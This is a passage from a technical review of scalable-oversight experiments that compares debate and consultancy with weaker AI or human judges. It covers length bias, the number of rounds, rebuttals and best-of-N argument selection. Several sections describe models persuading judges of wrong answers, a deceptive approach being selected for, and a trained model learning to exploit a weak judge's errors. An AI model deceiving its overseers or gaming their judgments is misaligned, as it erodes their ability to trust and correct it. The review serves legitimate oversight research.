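M is the difference between the two models, d is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and I accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. The number φ measures how much the judge's verdict depends on length. The logistic function turns the total into a probability, and tanh levels off, so further words make little difference once an answer is much longer than its rival. The second step sets d to zero and calculates how often the model would have won if the answers had been equally long.

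After this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction didn't completely remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's corrected win rate from 23% to 29% by changing the requested length.

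A similar regression for oversight protocols might be

log-odds of a correct verdict = k + β × D + γ × (w − w₀) + question effect

where D is 1 for debate and 0 for consultancy, w is the number of words in the transcript, and w₀ is a reference length. β would then be debate's lead at equal length, and γ the effect of extra words.

Adjusting for length in the analysis only works if the lengths overlap. Suppose that every debate has 900 words and every consultancy has 450, and that debate leads by ten points. The whole lead could come from the opponent or from the extra 450 words, and the data would fit equally well. Running more debates and consultancies of the same lengths wouldn't separate the two explanations.

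Xu and colleagues prove a related result for judges that compare answers. Suppose that each answer has its own quality θ and a fixed length x, and that the judge responds to θ + c × x, where c is the bias. Adding δ × x to every answer's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves all the predictions unchanged:

(θ + δ × x) + (c − δ) × x = θ + c × x

The verdicts therefore can't show how much of a long answer's success comes from quality and how much from length bias. In 48 real sets of judgements, even 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about this split. Any correction has to assume how quality and length are related, and the usual assumption is that they aren't. When longer answers really are better, the correction removes some of the credit they earned for quality along with the bias. Xu and colleagues found that the correction began to do more harm than good when the correlation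 between quality and length reached 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up.

Dubois and colleagues avoid the exact form of this problem by giving each model one overall quality and adjusting it for the difficulty of the instruction, so that they can estimate the bias from variation in the length of a model's answers. But a model may write more when it has more to say. They also show that someone can exploit the correction by cutting a model's poor answers to a few characters, because the regression then attributes their failure to their length. When GPT-4's answers were cut this way, the correction raised their win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%, and an adjustment that restrains φ brought it down only to 12.2%. Oversight could have the same problem if consultants write less when they have a weak case, since the regression would attribute some of their failures to length.

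Correcting for length, like setting a fixed word limit, also removes any benefit that comes from the opponent's extra text. Hard questions may lead to both longer arguments and more mistakes, which would make length look harmful even if it isn't.

Deliberately varying length solves most of these problems. Xu and colleagues showed that the bias can be estimated when the same content appears at two lengths. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed interpretations of medical reports, measured how scores changed with length, and used the result to adjust scores to a reference length.

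An oversight experiment could assign short and long length limits at random within each protocol, much as Khan and colleagues compared short and long arguments in their fifth experiment. Each protocol should have its own value of γ, since extra words might help judges of debate and mislead judges of consultancy. The experiment would then estimate debate's lead separately for each length.

### Equal words and unequal evidence

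Transcripts of equal length can differ in how much they quote. Khan and colleagues think their model judges did worst with arguments alone because speakers defending wrong answers can lie more easily in their own words. A transcript with more quotation and less commentary could therefore help the judge more at the same length.

Khan and colleagues' debaters all had the same word limit but used it differently. Stronger debaters used longer quotations and more verified ones, while weaker debaters more often invented or repeated quotations. Claude models used many short quotations. The researchers also told debaters not to end with a summary, because it wasted words.

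On hidden-text tasks, a better measure than total words might be how many words of the story the judge has seen in verified quotations, counting repeated passages once. If the two speakers in a 900-word debate quote a total of 360 words, but 120 of those repeat earlier quotations, the judge has seen 240 words of the story. A 900-word consultancy that quotes 300 words with no repeats shows the judge more of it. Researchers could calculate this automatically, because the program that verifies quotations already finds them in the story.

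The count would still not measure relevance. In the debate about Teena, the decisive quotation was her mother asking what a radioisotope is, which helped the judge more than a much longer extract from the lecture on isotopes. The count is also unavailable for tasks without a hidden text. On a coding problem, a critic may need only one line to give an input that makes the program fail, while the author's defence of the program runs to several paragraphs.

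## Number of rounds

Adding a round to a debate gives the judge more to read, gives each speaker a chance to answer the other, and requires more model calls. In interactive protocols, the judge can also ask another question. If judges are more accurate after an added round, any of these changes could be the cause.

The chance to reply matters most for the theory of debate, but in the experiments so far, the first round provides most of the benefit. However, almost all of those experiments used models not trained to debate.

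### Who can reply, and who gets the last word

With equal rounds, a debate has twice as many arguments as a consultancy, but not all of them can be replies. In a simultaneous debate, where both speakers write at the same time, nobody can reply in the first round. Over R rounds,

replies in a simultaneous debate = 2 × (R − 1)

In a sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument before writing. Every argument except the very first can therefore be a reply:

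replies in a sequential debate = 2 × R − 1

In a three-round debate, debaters can make four rebuttals if they speak simultaneously and five if they take turns. Cutting the debate to one round leaves no rebuttals in the simultaneous format and one in the sequential format, so a one-round simultaneous debate is almost the same as a double consultancy.

The order of turns also determines which arguments go unanswered. In a simultaneous debate, neither speaker can answer the other's final argument, while in a sequential debate only the second speaker's final argument goes unanswered. If the model defending the wrong answer about Teena had spoken second and waited until the last round to mention the lecture on isotopes, its opponent could not have replied that the lecture took place at dinner.

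Kenton and colleagues compared the two orders, with one draft per argument, and found no significant difference in judge accuracy. They conclude that the asymmetry is unimportant, but accuracy is not a sensitive test of it. If each debater speaks second half of the time, a moderate advantage from having the last word largely cancels out, because it raises accuracy when the correct debater speaks last and lowers it when the other does. Researchers who use sequential turns should also report how often the second speaker wins.

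### Tests with one to six rounds

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran early tests in which people both wrote and judged the arguments. On hard QuALITY questions, a single round of arguments for two competing answers did not make judges significantly more accurate. A follow-up study added a round of counter-arguments, which didn't help either. Michael and colleagues later had more success with human debaters on the same dataset, but they also changed things other than the number of rounds.

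Khan and colleagues tested up to six rounds on 400 QuALITY questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the speaker and each argument chosen from 16 drafts. In debate, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo judges remained accurate in longer debates, but GPT-3.5-Turbo judges became significantly less accurate after the second round. In consultancy, judges became more accurate with more rounds.

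The researchers think GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't weigh the arguments well as the debate went on. The transcript's length may have contributed. They don't report changing their word limits for this test, and their usual limits allow up to 300 words in a one-round debate and up to 1,800 in a six-round debate.

They also suggest that accuracy failed to rise because the debater defending the wrong answer became more persuasive in later rounds. Their scoring data fit this explanation poorly, because GPT-4-Turbo's ratings of the drafts fell from round to round for that debater and rose for its opponent. Perhaps later rounds mostly made the judge more confident in verdicts it would have reached anyway, which wouldn't change accuracy.

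In consultancy, consultants persuaded the judge less often as the rounds went on, whether they argued for the right answer or the wrong one. Since accuracy rose, the judge must have become more sceptical of the wrong consultants than of the right ones. Khan and colleagues suspect that asking questions made the judge less inclined to agree. But each new round of consultancy added both a question and another argument, so the test can't show which helped. The comparison with debate is also uneven, because the judge in an ordinary debate asks no questions.

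Despite these results, Khan and colleagues used three rounds in all their main experiments. They considered this the minimum for real interaction, since a debater can criticise the opponent in round two and defend itself in round three. Three rounds also give a human judge two chances to intervene. They did not vary the number of rounds with human judges. None of the 16 judges they surveyed said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% said more than three rounds would be useful. People may therefore benefit more from later rounds than the models did, but the survey measured opinions rather than accuracy.

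### A short debate against a long consultancy

Kenton and colleagues cut debate and consultancy from three rounds to one and found no significant effect on judge accuracy across nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. The cut removed all the rebuttals from debate. In consultancy, it removed the later arguments and both of the judge's questions, so neither seems to have helped much there.

The test also allows a comparison between a one-round debate and a three-round consultancy. At 150 words per argument, the judge sees up to 300 words in the debate and up to 450 in the consultancy, so if the debate is still ahead, extra text can't explain its lead.

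This is likely for the hidden-text tasks and for the text-only tasks with nothing hidden. Debate beat consultancy on both at three rounds, and reducing the number of rounds did not significantly change either protocol's results. Comparing one-round debate with three-round consultancy would still not equalize compute. If the consultants wrote one draft per argument, the debate would take eight drafts and the consultancy three.

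### Two turns or four

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) compared two turns with four on 100 grade-school maths problems. The speakers were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. The Claude models could sometimes use a calculator.

Instead of judge accuracy, the study measures how much better a speaker does by arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. Let p be the probability the judge gives to the right answer when the speaker defends it, and q the probability it gives to the wrong answer when the speaker defends that. The formula behind the reported scores simplifies to

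agent score difference = 2 × (p − q)

A score of 2 means that the judge always believes honest speakers and never believes dishonest ones.

| | Two turns | Four turns |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous debate | 1.383 | 1.423 |
| Sequential debate | 1.387 | 1.366 |
| Consultancy, consultant starts | 0.348 | 0.327 |
| Consultancy, judge starts | 0.367 | 0.283 |

In a simultaneous debate between copies of one model, the judge sees the same transcript whichever side the speaker takes, so q = 1 − p and the score equals 4p − 2. The scores in the top row therefore correspond to average probabilities of 84.6% and 85.6% for the right answer, a difference of one percentage point from doubling the number of turns. In sequential debate, scores moved slightly in the other direction, and the study found no significant effect of turn order or the number of turns. The paper uses "turns" and "rounds" interchangeably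 for these settings, so four sequential turns could mean four arguments or eight.

Without any help, the judge already gave the right answer an average probability of about 81%. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that such simple problems may not need more turns. In the original theory of debate, extra rounds help with problems higher up the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes in which each level adds another layer of "for every move, is there a reply?" Grade-school arithmetic doesn't have this layered structure. Sudhir and colleagues recommend repeating the test on much harder mathematics.

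These results also give reason to doubt that a judge's questions make consultancy safer. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.229 when it read a single argument and asked no questions, far above the score for any version of consultancy. The consultants had a different prompt, so the questions may not explain the whole gap. In preliminary tests with a Qwen model, Elasky and colleagues found that letting the judge ask questions did not significantly affect accuracy.

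*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) shows a clearer benefit from several rounds. In it, copies of the small model Qwen3-14B debate whether a chatbot's response to an attempted jailbreak is harmful. Agreement with the benchmark's labels, measured by κ, a statistic that corrects for chance, rose from 0.571 without debate to 0.696 after one round and 0.733 after three, then slipped to 0.722 after five. About three-quarters of the improvement came in the first round. The system has no judge weaker than the debaters, so it's only indirect evidence about oversight.

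### One critique with and without rebuttals

The most detailed evidence on rebuttals comes from a May 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues. They used a form of debate in which one model, the proposer, solves a problem and another, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the solution. Both then give two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline was two rounds of open consultancy by the proposer.

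The judge could see the whole problem. The 976 coding problems were those left after filtering CodeContests+, a set of programming-contest questions with hidden tests. The logic problems were the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where a solver must infer a rule from examples and produce an exact grid of coloured cells.

The researchers measured macro-F1 because the proposers were usually right. Qwen3.5-122B solves 74% of the coding problems, so a judge that approved everything would be 74% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.42 because its F1 on the incorrect solutions would be zero.

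| Debaters and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Debate's gain over consultancy in macro-F1 | Same verdict with and without rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points | 94.1% |
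| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points | 93.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points | 86.6% |

Debate produced significant gains for the first three pairings and none for the other two. With the simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, so the range is about 7 to 16 points. Giving consultancy a second consultant didn't close the gap on code.

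The pairings that gained were those in which the critic was better at recognising correct solutions than the judge was when it saw only the solution, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. This is only a hypothesis, because it is based on five pairings.

In one coding problem, the task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The proposer's program accepted any total of at least n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge then worked through a three-node tree, found that its total can't be below 5, and rejected the program.

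To find out what the rebuttals contributed, the researchers gave the judge only the solution and the critic's opening assessment. On the three pairings that benefited from debate, the judge reached the same verdict as in the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The rebuttals changed the judge's error rate by less than one percentage point, and sometimes increased it.

This shortened debate also outperformed a longer consultancy. With the larger Qwen pairing, the judge scored 0.846 after one critique and 0.692 after two rounds of consultancy. The simpler judge prompt narrowed this lead but didn't remove it. The lead can't come from using more tokens, because the shortened debate used about 30,600 per problem and the consultancy about 38,000, not counting the solution that both started from.

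The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, reacted differently. The rebuttals changed 132 of its 988 verdicts, 104 of them from rejecting the solution to approving it, but its error rate barely changed. The rebuttals evidently persuaded this judge without making it more accurate, which a comparison of average scores would not have shown.

### How small an effect these tests could detect

A difference between two protocols may be non-significant only because the experiment was too small, so it doesn't show that the protocols are equally good. With 400 questions and accuracy near 75%, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two settings is about 6 percentage points either way. For one of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, with 128 questions, it is about 11 points. These intervals treat the verdicts as independent, and using the same questions in both settings usually narrows them. Even so, a real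 gain of 3 or 4 points from extra rounds could easily have gone unnoticed.

For the two pairings on which debate didn't beat consultancy, Elasky and colleagues calculate that they would probably have detected gains of more than about 3 to 5 points in macro-F1, so they rule out a large benefit but not a small one.

The counts of matching verdicts give stronger evidence about rebuttals. If two formats produce the same verdict on 96.3% of a set of questions, their accuracy on that set can differ by at most 3.7 points, even if every changed verdict moves in the same direction. The limit is 0.8 points for the Gemini pairing and 5.9 for the Opus pairing. These limits apply only to the problems tested, and the logic results come from only about 120 of them.

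To show that extra rounds make no practical difference, researchers should choose a margin in advance, such as 3 percentage points, and check whether the whole confidence interval falls within it. The number of questions needed depends on how often the extra rounds change the verdict. An interval of 3 points either way requires about 260 questions if extra rounds change 6% of verdicts and about 850 if they change 20%.

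### Separating rounds from length

Most of these tests add or remove whole arguments, so the amount of text changes with the number of rounds. Fixing the total number of words avoids this. Two debaters could share 1,200 words in each of the following ways:

| | One round | Two rounds | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Words per argument | 600 | 300 | 150 |
| Words the judge reads | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
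| Possible replies, with simultaneous turns | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Earlier arguments the speakers read | 0 words | 1,200 words | 3,600 words |

A one-round debate with 150 words per argument, for a total of 300 words, would complete the design. Comparing it with the one-round debate of 1,200 words would show the effect of extra text, and comparing that longer debate with the four-round debate of the same length would show the effect of dividing the text into rounds.

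Dividing the text into rounds could help even without rebuttals, for example because the speakers plan four times instead of once. A double consultancy with the same four rounds would test for this, with each consultant writing 150 words per round. If debate still does better, the likely reason is that the debaters can reply to each other.

The judge shouldn't ask questions in this experiment, because more rounds would mean more questions. Speakers should write only one draft per round, since choosing the best of several would give the four-round debaters more chances to select. A limit on hidden reasoning should apply to the whole debate, not to each argument. Speakers in longer debates would still process the story more often, so the design equalizes how much the judge reads but not the total computation.

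It would take less compute to run only four-round debates and ask the judge for a verdict after each round. This shows what later rounds add to the same opening arguments, but the first round of a long debate isn't the same as a one-round debate. Carro and colleagues, for instance, told their debaters that there would be three rounds and asked them not to end with a summary because more rounds would follow. A debater who expects more rounds may also save evidence for later. Judging after the first round would then make one-round debate look worse than it is.

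### Trained debaters

Defenders of longer debates can reply that models not trained to debate may not know how to use a rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues call their result on rounds a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, but add that the result could change if training teaches models to attack what their opponent said in the previous round. The theoretical guarantees for debate also apply only to debaters that have already learned to debate well.

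The transcripts give this reply some support. In 26% of the failed debates that Khan and colleagues reviewed, the debater defending the right answer did not respond adequately to its opponent. Another common fault was repeating quotations from earlier rounds instead of presenting new evidence. In one of Elasky and colleagues' coding debates, the critic skipped a line when tracing a correct program and rejected the program as a result. The proposer's rebuttal identified the missing line, but the critic repeated the faulty trace.

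Choosing the most persuasive of 16 drafts improves each argument separately, but it can't teach a debater to plan across rounds, for example by asking in round one for a commitment that it can exploit in round two.

The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, which trained a model under a weaker judge, provides more direct evidence. The judge saw a solution and a critique in one version, and in another the model that wrote the solution could also answer the critique. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors sooner, but adding the rebuttal compensated for this. An extra turn may therefore be worth more in training than the tests of untrained models suggest.

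The rebuttal also gave the judge more text and the solver the last word, so the gain might not come from answering the critique. A fairer test would train both versions with the same total word limit for everything after the solution.

Better debaters won't be enough if the judge ignores what they say. In one coding problem that Elasky and colleagues gave to the gpt-oss models, the correct answer for input 0 was 1, but the proposer's program printed 4. The critic identified this input in the last round, which was decisive evidence against the program, but the judge did not check it against the code. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero and approved it with 99% confidence.

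## Best-of-N selection of arguments

In best-of-N selection, a speaker model drafts N arguments each round, a preference model rates how persuasive they are, and the judge sees only the top-rated draft. The transcript omits the discarded drafts, so two protocols can match in rounds and word counts while one shows the judge much more carefully chosen arguments.

### How the selection works

Khan and colleagues chose each debate argument in five steps:

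1. The debater writes N drafts from the same prompt, each with its own hidden reasoning. A fairly high temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, keeps the drafts from being too alike.
2. A program strips out the hidden reasoning and checks the quotations against the story.
3. The program adds each draft to the transcript so far, followed by a dummy reply from the opponent: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." Both debaters write at the same time, so the opponent's real argument isn't available yet.
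4. The preference model, which can't see the story, reads the result and predicts which answer is correct. The draft's score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the debater's answer.
5. The draft with the highest score goes into the transcript.

In one published example, the debater had to argue that a story's narrator doesn't see a man called Ildwar Gorb as a hero. One draft quoted the narrator dismissing Gorb with "Good-by, Mr. Gorb" and scored −0.00015, which is a probability of 99.98%. Another scored −0.048, or 95.4%, perhaps because it quoted the narrator admitting that Gorb is clever.

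Both probabilities are high because the dummy reply contains no evidence. The preference model therefore gives high scores to drafts that are persuasive when nobody answers them, and it may miss a weakness that a real opponent would point out. Scoring becomes more realistic in later rounds, when the transcript contains the opponent's earlier arguments.

Kenton and colleagues used a simpler version. The debater model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, read four drafts side by side and picked the most persuasive. They had no access to the probabilities that the first method needs, and they thought comparing the drafts with each other was more principled than comparing them with a dummy. They also expected the debater model to be the strongest judge of arguments available.

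This version needs only one scoring call per argument, but it selects arguments that persuade the debater model, and these may not persuade a weaker judge. For example, debate became less accurate when Khan and colleagues replaced their usual preference model, GPT-4-Turbo, with GPT-4-Base and kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They then used the same model for both roles.

### How strongly N selects

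The standard measure of selection pressure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chosen arguments and ordinary drafts, which measures how far choosing has shifted the distribution. For best-of-N it has a simple formula, using natural logarithms:

selection pressure = log N − (N − 1)/N

To see where this comes from, let u be the share of all possible drafts that score lower than a given draft. For an ordinary draft, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The best of N drafts falls below u only if all N of them do, which has probability u^N, so its probability density is N × u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the chosen drafts:

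log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u) = log N − (N − 1)/N

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/N for the best of N drafts.

| Drafts per argument (N) | Selection pressure | Average percentile of the chosen draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50th |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80th |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94th |
| 32 | 2.50 | 97th |

Best-of-16 therefore applies almost three times the pressure of best-of-4, for four times as many drafts.

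The formula assumes that the drafts are independent and never tie. It also measures movement up the preference model's ranking, not the effect on the judge. If the drafts are nearly the same, or the judge's preferences differ from the preference model's, even a large N will change few verdicts.

Selection also can't make up for a much weaker model. On Khan and colleagues' persuasiveness scale, which sets Claude 2.1 with a single draft at zero, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored −60 with 16 drafts, while Claude 2.1 scored 79 with four. But human judges' accuracy was very similar for debates by either of these two debaters, so ratings from model judges may be a poor guide to what persuades people.

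The debaters' temperature in that study also rose with N, from 0.4 for a single draft to 0.8 for up to 16 drafts and 1.0 for 32. GPT-4-Turbo's persuasiveness stopped rising beyond 16 drafts, and the researchers suspect that the higher temperature made the drafts too varied. Temperature may also explain part of the difference between one draft and 16.

### Opposite effects in debate and consultancy

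Raising N multiplies the hidden computation used to produce each argument. It can also change the evidence the judge sees, since Khan and colleagues found that selected arguments contained more verified quotations on average. Giving each protocol the same N could account for both effects if N affected the protocols in the same way.

With model judges, choosing from more drafts made both debaters and consultants more persuasive, but judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Debate's lead therefore depends on the N that experimenters choose. A study with 16 drafts should find a larger lead than one with a single draft, even if each study gives both protocols the same number of drafts.

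Part of the fall in consultancy follows from arithmetic. With a and b again standing for the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, accuracy is ½ + ½ × (a − b) and the consultant's win rate is w = ½ × (a + b). Since a can't exceed 1, for any win rate of at least 50%

judge accuracy ≤ 1.5 − w

A consultant who persuades the judge 80% of the time limits the judge's accuracy to 70%, and one who does so 90% of the time limits it to 60%. Best-of-N raises the consultant's win rate, so it lowers this limit. Debate between two copies of one model has no such limit, because one copy wins whenever the other loses and their average win rate stays at 50%. Accuracy in debate rises if selection helps the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer.

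Accuracy can also fall when it is well below the ceiling, if selection helps consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues observed this, and suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers and poorly for incorrect ones, so extra drafts mostly give consultants arguing for wrong answers more chances to find a deceptive approach that works.

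The same might have happened in debate. The preference model's scores varied more between drafts for the debater defending the wrong answer, so selection had more bad drafts to discard on that side. Debate still became more accurate, possibly because the wrong debater's best draft easily beats a dummy reply but then has to hold up against a real opponent. Researchers could test this by applying best-of-N to double consultancy, where nobody replies.

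The ceiling also depends on the consultant defending a wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant usually picks the right answer, so a more persuasive consultant could make the judge more accurate overall. The fall in accuracy with N is a result for assigned consultancy and may not hold for the open version.

Debate seems to outperform consultancy with human judges even without best-of-N selection. In the first of Khan and colleagues' human experiments, which used neither best-of-N nor critiques, debate beat consultancy over 567 judgements on 32 questions. The later experiments differed in too many other settings to show how much selection added.

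### Unequal selection in published comparisons

In Khan and colleagues' seventh human experiment, consultants used best-of-16, while debaters used best-of-4 together with critique-and-refinement, which rewrites a draft in response to a critique.

These settings are closer than they look. With N drafts and C critiques, the procedure drafts N arguments, writes C critiques of the best one, and then writes N new versions:

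calls per argument = 2 × N + C

Best-of-4 with eight critiques takes 16 calls, the same as best-of-16. The debaters in the seventh experiment had six critiques, so they used 14 calls per argument, while the consultants used 16. Over three rounds, a debate takes 84 calls and a consultancy takes 48, because a debate has two speakers.

Equal numbers of calls don't make arguments equally persuasive, though. In tournaments with model judges, best-of-16 beat best-of-4 with eight critiques, so the consultants in the seventh experiment probably had the stronger method. If people respond to selection as model judges do, this lowered consultancy's accuracy and made debate look better by comparison, but the debaters' weaker method also lowered debate's accuracy. With 241 judgements on 16 questions, the experiment can't separate the two effects. The main human experiment, which came next, used best-of-16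 for both protocols.

Kenton and colleagues used default sampling options unless they said otherwise, and they specified best-of-4 only for debate, so their consultants probably wrote one draft of each argument. If so, the selection pressure per argument was 0.64 for debaters and zero for consultants.

The study also tested debate with a single draft instead of four. Using four drafts raised the debaters' persuasiveness ratings, but the change in judge accuracy was small and not significant. Unequal selection is therefore unlikely to explain why debate beat consultancy in this study.

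The two studies disagree about whether selection helps debate, possibly because their methods and tasks differed. Kenton and colleagues had the debater model choose the best of 4 drafts, while Khan and colleagues had the judge's own model choose the best of 16. Best-of-4 is much weaker selection than best-of-16. In many of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, the judge also had the same information as the debaters, and on those tasks the verdict depended less on how strong the debaters were. An experiment that crossed the two selection methods with N = 4 and N = 16 on one task would show which difference matters.

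### A ranking that reversed at four drafts

The clearest example of N changing a conclusion comes from a study Elasky and Nakasako published in February 2026. Its results were mostly bad for debate. The speakers chose their own positions, and the judge could rule that both proposed answers were right or both wrong. The tasks were visual puzzles from ARC-AGI and programming problems from BigCodeBench+, their cleaned-up version of an existing benchmark. GPT-5-nano judged arguments by GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged arguments by Qwen3-8B.

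In the dual-proposer format, two models each proposed a solution. In the single-proposer format, one model proposed a solution and a critic challenged it. Matching consultancies had the same number of proposers but no interaction. After the solutions, every format had two rounds of speeches. The researchers ran each format with one draft per speech and with four.

The experiments covered 16 conditions, combining two tasks, two model families, two proposer formats and two values of N. Debate was less accurate than consultancy in 11 conditions, tied in four and more accurate in one. In the dual-proposer format, debate was significantly worse in six of eight comparisons. Both protocols in that format had two speakers, the same number of speeches and the same N, so extra drafts can't explain the difference.

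The arguments seemed to help the judge little. When Elasky and Nakasako showed the judge only the proposed solutions, without the speeches, its verdicts were at least as accurate in nearly every condition. Any gains the protocols made over the judge working alone came from access to a stronger model's answers.

Debate failed mainly because it led the judge to approve wrong solutions. On the programming problems with two GPT-5-mini proposers, the judge approved 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no speeches, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both proposers were wrong, its verdicts were right 62% of the time with consultancy and 11% with debate. Speeches changed 4.6% of verdicts in dual consultancy and 21% in debate, where about three-quarters of the changes were for the worse. The researchers think the judge sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections and concludes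 that one of them must be right.

Selection changed the picture on ARC-AGI. These are the accuracies for GPT-5-mini with a single proposer:

| | One draft | Four drafts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 72.6% | 80.1% | +7.5 points |
| Consultancy | 78.0% | 75.0% | −3.0 points |
| Debate's lead | −5.4 points | +5.1 points | +10.5 points |

Consultancy appeared better with single drafts but worse with best-of-4, so a researcher who tested only one setting would have missed the reversal.

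The 10.5 points in the bottom corner are a difference in differences:

(debate with 4 drafts − debate with 1) − (consultancy with 4 drafts − consultancy with 1)

Subtracting consultancy's change in accuracy from debate's removes any effect that four drafts have on both protocols equally. The difference measures how much more selection helps debate than consultancy. Determining which protocol is better requires the four accuracies themselves.

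The Qwen models showed a similar effect on ARC-AGI, with a difference in differences of 8.8 points. On the programming problems with a single proposer, selection slightly favoured consultancy, by 1.9 points for the GPT-5 models and 2.3 for Qwen. The other four comparisons, all with two proposers, showed no significant difference. With eight comparisons, a cautious threshold for significance is 0.05 ÷ 8, or about 0.006. The two ARC-AGI results and the Qwen result on programming meet it (p < 0.001 for each), but the GPT-5 result on programming does not (p = 0.009).

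Elasky and Nakasako suggest that selection helps debate more than consultancy because debate speeches vary more in quality. On ARC-AGI, selecting from four drafts cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 14.7 percentage points after single-proposer debate, but left it about the same after consultancy. On the programming problems, the GPT-5 proposers were usually right, so every protocol had less room to improve.

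Debate also used more drafts in the one comparison it won. At four drafts per speech, two debaters giving two speeches each wrote 16 drafts, while the single consultant wrote eight. More drafts might not have helped the consultant, since consultancy's accuracy fell as N rose from one to four. A more serious limitation is that selection made debate better than consultancy on ARC-AGI but not clearly better than showing the judge no speeches, which did about as well as the best format with speeches.

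The same researchers later gave reasons to discount some of the February results. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explain that they abandoned the dual-proposer format because debaters had no incentive to engage with each other when only the quality of their answers counted. They also dropped BigCodeBench because its labels were unreliable and ARC-AGI because their models had solved nearly all of it. With a single proposer, a critic free to agree or disagree, and better datasets, debate improved the judge's scores in five of eight combinations of models and subject.

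Bad labels could bias results especially against debate. Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 of the 1,140 original BigCodeBench problems and ambiguous specifications in 208. They built BigCodeBench+ to repair these faults, but some may remain. If a solution meets the written specification but fails a faulty test, the benchmark counts it as wrong, and a debate that persuades the judge to approve it looks harmful. This problem doesn't affect the positive result for best-of-4, which comes from ARC-AGI, but nobody has yet shown that the result holds on the newer datasets.

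### Controlling for selection

The simplest control is to give every argument the same N. This applies equal selection pressure to each argument, but debate still gets twice as many drafts as consultancy. Giving the consultant best-of-32 or six shorter arguments equalizes the number of drafts but makes the selection pressure unequal.

The selection pressure on each speaker adds up over its arguments, because each new argument is chosen based on the transcript so far. The table compares four designs, counting only the drafts that reach the preference model. In all four, each debater writes three arguments with best-of-16, which gives 96 drafts per debate and a total pressure of 5.5 for each answer.

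| Consultant's arguments | Consultant's N | Consultant's drafts | Total pressure behind the consultant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 48 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 32 | 96 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 16 | 96 | 11.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 5.8 |

Giving the consultant six short arguments equalizes words and drafts, but with best-of-16 the consultant's answer gets twice as much selection as each debater's. Since selection tends to make assigned consultancy less accurate, this could favour debate. Reducing the consultant's N to 6 makes the selection pressure roughly equal, but the consultant then uses little more than a third as many drafts as debate.

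Selection pressure that is equal by the formula may also raise speakers' persuasiveness by different amounts. The formula doesn't cover critique-and-refinement, because rewriting produces arguments that weren't among the original drafts. It also leaves out temperature, the length of the drafts and how well the preference model predicts the judge. Researchers should keep these the same across protocols where they can, and measure how much selection raises each speaker's win rate.

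A better approach is to run both protocols at several values of N, such as 1, 4 and 16, with the temperature fixed. If debate leads at all three, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of N. If debate leads at some values and trails at others, as it did on ARC-AGI, reporting a single percentage would be misleading. N = 1 is particularly useful because it shows how the protocols perform without selection.

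Testing a one-round protocol at both N = 4 and N = 16 takes little more compute than testing it at N = 16 alone, because researchers can draw random groups of four from the same 16 drafts and ask the judge about the best draft from each group. Longer protocols need a separate run for each N, because the drafts in round two respond to whichever arguments were selected in round one.

Someone choosing a protocol would want to compare the options with each at its best N. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that this N is large for debate and small for assigned consultancy.

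### Selection as a stand-in for training

Some researchers would object to counting the compute used for discarded drafts at all. The original proposal for debate was to train the debaters on the judge's verdicts. Best-of-N imitates that training with less compute by keeping the arguments the judge is likely to reward, without changing the model. Kenton and colleagues describe best-of-N as a proxy for training, so they treat its failure to improve accuracy as a mildly negative sign for training with debate.

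On this view, counting all 96 drafts overstates the compute a debate would use in practice. A trained debater could write one good draft per argument, and the developer would only have to train it once. If training took as much compute as 10 million drafts and the debater then took part in a million debates, training would add only 10 drafts' worth of compute to each debate.

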